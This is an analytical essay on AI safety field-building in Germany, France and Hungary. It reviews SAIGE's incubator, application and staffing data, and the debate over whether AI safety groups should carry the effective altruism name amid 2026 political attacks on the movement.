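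SAIGE's main programme is an online incubator based on one AI Safety Saarland had run. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Incubator (Spring 2026)* describes the first round, which was due to last from April to July. Participants take a two-week introduction to AI safety, unless they already know the material, and then spend about eight hours a week on a project with a mentor.

SAIGE received 69 "mentorship applications" for this round and accepted 22 (32%). These were most likely offers to mentor a project rather than requests for training, because SAIGE had set a February deadline for mentors and opened the incubator to participants only in March, and its advisers reviewed the proposed projects. SAIGE could therefore choose among mentors, which is impressive for a new group with no funding, but the acceptance rate does not measure how selective it was with participants. It does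 not appear to have published how many people took part, how many finished or what they did afterwards.

Nearly 300 people registered for SAIGE's launch event, and by late February 43 professionals had applied to the Pivot Track, its scheme for people changing careers. SAIGE was also helping to start local groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. On 28 April it held its first in-person event, a talk in Berlin on the skills the field needs. SAIGE's event page, *Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), lists 85 attendees.

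SAIGE left an introductory course off its list of priorities because it could not quantify what such a course would achieve. This was reasonable given results like those of AI Safety Collab Germany. However, SAIGE's own definition of success is loose. It includes jobs and new organisations, but also unpaid work such as advising policymakers or giving educational talks.

In its funding appeal, SAIGE described several ways it might fail. Participants might not be good enough for AI safety employers to hire. They would then return to ordinary technology jobs, and the project would have little or no counterfactual effect. The German word *Sicherheit* might make engineers think of industrial safety or data protection rather than AI safety. The project also depended heavily on Wang, who was paying for it personally.

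SAIGE raised money fairly quickly, with Manifund listing about $89,000 in donations by autumn 2026, including a single gift of $80,000. Another $30,000 went to a conference, which SAIGE's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* describes as an event on governance and policy for around 230 people, with a display of incubator projects. Wang was SAIGE's only full-time worker for about six months, until Johannes Koch became the second. SAIGE has since advertised for someone to launch a residential fellowship for young European researchers in Berlin, in Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Fellowship Manager*. The fellowship does not yet seem to have produced any results.

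SAIGE has close ties to the effective altruism movement but does not use its name. Its advisers have included the directors of EA UK and EA Switzerland, and it recruits on an EA jobs board. It has also inherited part of EA Germany's abandoned plan. When Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, asked for more German-language material, Wang replied that 12 volunteers were ready to translate but that SAIGE needed central staff to use them well.

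### AI Safety Berlin

AI Safety Berlin is a looser network of people in the city who work in research, policy and field-building. It organises talks and discussions rather than a course with a fixed cohort. Its largest event with a published count seems to be *Getting European AI Right*, a 2026 evening at the Hertie School, a university for public policy, run with a student group there. The event page lists 206 attendees. They questioned two people who helped write *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe loses its economic and political weight, then talked in small groups with people who work in AI safety and policy. As with the EA conferences, these conversations may have changed someone's career, but AI Safety Berlin does not appear to have published any follow-up.

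## Should AI safety work carry the effective altruism name?

CeSIA, ML4Good and SAIGE all recruit under the name of AI safety, although each has had founders, funders or advisers from the effective altruism movement. EA Germany planned to do the same for its AI safety projects, but never started them. People in the movement have debated this choice since at least 2023, when public interest in AI rose quickly and organisers of EA groups began to wonder whether to run AI safety groups instead.

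### The case for EA groups

In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023), who worked in the CEA team that supports groups, gave organisers reasons to stay. Gledhill thought the question "how do I do the most good" attracts talented people whom an AI safety group would miss, and wanted people with EA values in important positions when critical decisions about AI are made. Gledhill added that if the dangers of AI turn out differently from what the movement expects, there will still be "a network of people that care about EA ideas" who can turn to something else.

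Gledhill cited a 2020 survey, in which 42% of respondents mentioned local groups, as evidence that EA groups work. This is weak support because the survey reached people who had stayed in the movement, not those who had tried a group and left.

Milena Canzler replied that Gledhill had left out what a community does for people who have already chosen a career. Someone whose colleagues hold very different values may need like-minded friends to help them stick to their career plan. Canzler also disliked the suggestion that EA groups exist mainly to recruit people for AI safety.

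Pham, a former co-director of EA Switzerland who now leads programmes at EA France, argued for openness in *On Owning Our EA Affiliation* in August 2024. When people who owe something to effective altruism keep quiet about it, Pham argued, the public hears about the movement mainly during scandals, so the silence that spares each person a little trouble damages everyone's reputation. Pham described an AI governance organisation that had always disclosed its founders' EA ties and its funding. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, an episode many people linked to effective altruism, Pham expected the organisation to have lost trust, but its leaders said their contacts had come to them for help understanding the events. This is encouraging, but it is one unnamed organisation's view of its own reputation.

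### The case for separate groups

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (Jeyapragasan, 2023) made the fullest case for keeping AI safety groups separate from EA groups. Jeyapragasan had run both kinds, first leading an EA student group at Stanford and then helping set up MIT AI Alignment and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports student groups at Harvard and MIT.

Jeyapragasan argued mainly that the AI safety name attracts more people with the relevant skills. Organisers of a group with that name also have to learn the subject, which makes it easier for them to move into research later and gives graduate students and professors a reason to come. Many people who work full time on catastrophic risks from AI are not motivated mainly by altruism towards strangers or future generations, so persuading them of EA principles first is an unnecessary step. Paid student organisers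 and rented offices also look odd when a group presents itself as charitable.

The movement's reputation had also suffered from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading supporter of effective altruism. But Jeyapragasan found that this mattered less to students than expected, and cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of effective altruism had also heard of FTX.

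Other people want to separate the two for the sake of effective altruism. In the discussion of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023), a reader quoted William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. MacAskill thought AI safety "should have its own movement, separate from EA", and feared that otherwise "AI safety will end up eating EA". Movements against poverty and factory farming existed before effective altruism, but AI safety largely grew up inside it. Michael Plant compared effective altruism to a university, where people learn about their options and then leave.

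*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* (Wenk, 2025) applied the argument to Europe. Organisers can't advertise a general EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference, and people who care about other problems may leave groups where everyone talks about AI. As an example of the first difficulty, David Nash had described, in reply to Barnes, an attendee of a 2023 EA conference in London who learned that AI safety was on the programme only when a contact from an AI safety fellowship suggested going. Wenk proposed that each community refer people to the other when they would fit better there, and thought the extra cost might be the only disadvantage.

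### An EA organisation behind an AI safety label

An EA organisation can also provide staff and administration for a programme with an AI safety label, as EA Germany does for ML4Good Germany. Participants then see a course on the subject that interests them, and nobody has to build a new organisation to run it. In Hungary, the same staff run courses under both the EA and AI safety names.

The obvious objection to using another name is that it conceals who is behind the programme. Pham had a practical reason to try it, because several people had refused to speak at EA Switzerland's events or share them because they feared for their reputations. One would have taken part if the event had carried another name. Pham thought a project with a different name would probably have solved the problem, but still decided that EA Switzerland shouldn't set one up.

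*Branding AI Safety Groups*, a guide for organisers, responds to this objection with an example loosely based on real groups. A large EA city group advertises a technical AI safety course to the public but receives only a few applications, all from its own members. The guide attributes this to the advertisement, which contains nothing that appeals to a technical audience, rather than to the EA connection. It recommends fixing the advertisement without hiding the connection.

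A course website can therefore open with the curriculum and the teachers, and name the EA host and the funders further down. Pham set much the same standard, asking people to be open about their ties and not to announce them everywhere. The reply holds only if applicants can find the information before they commit. Somebody who first hears about the host at a residential camp has good reason to feel misled, even if the website mentions it in small print.

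### The name and who applies

Jeyapragasan reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes over the previous year, with similar outreach. About two dozen prize-winners from international competitions and students with serious research experience had taken part in the AI safety programmes, but very few of them had taken part in the EA ones. Jeyapragasan thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though a little less extreme. A reader at Carnegie Mellon had also seen strong interest in AI safety, with little overlap between the audiences for AI safety and EA.

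ChatGPT doesn't fully explain this, because the Harvard and MIT groups had done their autumn recruiting before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. More than 230 people had already applied for their introductory course, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), which the organisers published within days of the release. ChatGPT may well have helped in the spring. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that the Harvard group was doing more as public concern about AI grew.

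Differences between the organisers are a bigger problem for the comparison. More than a dozen people each gave the AI safety groups over ten hours a week, and several worked on them almost full time. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research in the field. The organisers advertised through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less weight on its ethical importance. "Similar levels of outreach" could therefore mean a similar number of emails, sent to different people with a different message. An EA group could copy some of these methods, such as the choice of mailing lists, without changing its name.

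The AI safety groups also had generous funding. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* records a grant of $387,741 for outreach and education that included the two student groups. Open Philanthropy gave another $151,678 for the lease of the Harvard group's office. The lease grant came after the autumn course, so it can't explain the applications to it, but the group already had an office by then. Jeyapragasan did not report how much money the EA groups had.

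A reader replying to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* wondered whether the group's technical pitch had worked partly because the organisers had done standard general outreach first, and asked how the group would have fared without it.

Application numbers also exaggerate the difference in lasting interest. Of about 130 people who enrolled in the autumn course, around 60 were still attending in early December. The drop-out rate was much higher at MIT, the university with the fivefold ratio, and the organisers suspected that a late start and the lack of an office there contributed.

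Hungary offers a fairer comparison, because largely the same people advertised both kinds of course in the same period and used paid social media advertisements for both. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together* covers four rounds of introductory courses from autumn 2023 to the end of 2024:

| Measure | EA Hungary | AI Safety Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 234 | 378 |
| Reached the fourth session | 68 | 113 |
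| Completed the course | 33 | 69 |
| Promising participants who came through advertisements | 22 | 23 |
| Staff time, autumn 2024 | 1.13 FTE | 2.18 FTE |

The AI safety courses had 1.6 times as many applications and about twice as many completions as the EA courses, but AI Safety Hungary also had about twice the staff time. EA Hungary produced 29 graduates per full-time worker, and AI Safety Hungary produced 32. The discussion leaders judged almost equal numbers of the people recruited through advertisements to be promising, though they may have meant different things by "promising" in the two courses. The staff also did work unrelated to these courses, and they did not report how much they spent on advertising each one.

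The Hungarian figures suggest that the AI safety name brings in more people, but the advantage is much smaller than at MIT, and some of it may come from extra effort. A course for the general public in Germany or France would probably be more like the Hungarian case. MIT is the more relevant precedent for recruiting machine learning PhD students, as EA Germany once planned to do.

### Whether people stay and think well about priorities

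Nobody seems to have followed recruits from AI safety groups and EA groups for long enough to compare their careers. Jeyapragasan conceded in 2023 that AI safety groups were too young for such a comparison, and that many of the people likely to have the most impact had come to effective altruism first and switched to AI later. AI safety groups had also emphasised careful reasoning less than EA groups do, and Jeyapragasan found it "slightly unnatural" to introduce. But Jeyapragasan had the impression, held with low confidence, that the most committed students were asking how to reduce the risk as much as possible rather than which problem was the most fun. This is a little surprising given how the groups had advertised themselves.

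Several people replied that they knew of graduates of AI safety programmes who had failed to find safety jobs, or had not wanted them, and had gone to work on making AI more capable. One commenter guessed that university groups produced one such researcher for every 10 to 50 who worked on safety. Another expected the ratio to be worse. None of them had data, and the ratio must depend partly on how many safety jobs there are. EffiSciences had encountered a similar shortage of safety jobs in France.

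Someone who has compared several problems can at least move to another one, such as pandemic prevention. This is the best reason to think that an EA introduction improves later decisions. But joining an EA group does not guarantee that people compare problems. David Manheim replied to Barnes that many AI safety people within the movement do not accept cause neutrality, the principle of working on whichever problem lets you do the most good, and are simply worried about a near-term threat. Another reader thought that people who struggle to find work may move to AI because funders pay for it, without being convinced. MacAskill had noticed that local groups are tempted to count new AI safety researchers, who are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

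The programme's content probably matters more than its name. An AI safety course can include a session on reasons to work on something else, and an EA group can skip that discussion if everyone there has already decided to work on AI.

### What the name costs in Germany and France

The most direct French evidence comes from Mieux Donner, a charity that raises money for organisations it considers highly effective. Its founders at first considered leaving effective altruism off their website. They later made the link more explicit, and in mid-2025 they reported very little pushback and called their earlier fears "unfounded". They found that most people in France had never heard of effective altruism, and that the few who had, typically five to ten years earlier, were now glad to donate.

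This is only partly reassuring for an AI safety group. Mieux Donner deals with donors, who have less to lose from an association with the movement than civil servants or professors do. Pham found refusals especially common among people in policy. People who dislike a name also tend to stay away without complaining, so an organisation can lose them without hearing any objections. If few people in France recognise the name, it does little harm but doesn't attract anyone either.

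Mieux Donner's report also predates the events of September 2026, when American officials attacked effective altruism by name after AI company leaders had called for slower development. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a senior Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public about AI. In a recent *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This helps the argument for a separate AI safety label, because the effective altruism name can become a political liability while concern about AI keeps growing.

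The attention has reached French readers. On 27 November 2026, the Paris-based review *Le Grand Continent* published a long explainer by Puel (2026), *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, which introduces effective altruism as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. Earlier that month, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), published by eNCA from the French news agency AFP, mentioned accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. French people who first hear of the movement now are likely to associate it with a dispute about AI, so Mieux Donner's experience may already be out of date.

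In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) criticized the movement from the opposite direction, arguing that it has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. A group with EA ties could therefore face suspicion both from people who think it exaggerates the danger and from people who think it won't oppose the companies responsible.

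Dropping the name gives limited protection. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose push for tougher AI regulation could make the United States less competitive. A group with EA ties that campaigns for regulation could face that charge whatever it calls itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies any link to the movement, but AFP still described him as a key figure in its early days. Anyone who looks up CeSIA's funders or SAIGE's advisers can quickly find the connection, so these groups have more to gain from disclosing it first. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complained that much of the movement stayed silent during the attacks and that its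 loudest minority was defining it, which is close to what Pham had predicted two years earlier.

There is even less evidence for Germany, as no German organisation seems to have published an account like Mieux Donner's. Nobody appears to have surveyed opinions of effective altruism in either country in 2025 or 2026.

### Two names with one staff

Separate organisations might waste scarce staff, since each needs its own accounts, newsletter and fundraising. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary avoid much of this waste. All four people who worked for EA Hungary in autumn 2024 also worked for AI Safety Hungary. The two groups planned in the same way and published a joint report because most of their operations overlapped. Each kept its own courses, newsletter and funding for group costs. CEA paid these costs for EA Hungary, and Open Philanthropy paid them for AI Safety Hungary. A second name can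 therefore bring in a second funder as well as extra work.

The arrangement took a lot of staff. Although they worked in a much smaller country, the two groups together had about 3.3 FTE in autumn 2024, more than EA Germany had that November and twice what EA France had in 2025. Even so, they lacked the time to give promising participants consistent career support. This was a serious gap, because they believed that most of their impact had come from helping a few very talented people into jobs. With fewer staff, EA Germany or EA France could copy the structure only by giving up some of its general work or raising more money.

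Some jobs are also easier to share than others. One person can book rooms and place advertisements for both groups, but AI Safety Hungary had separate leads for its technical and policy work. Such leads are hard to find. Chris Leong, replying to Gledhill, thought that far more people are suited to running EA groups than to running anything specific to AI safety. An EA organisation whose staff have no background in the field may do better to host a course run by people like the ML4Good organisers than to design its own.
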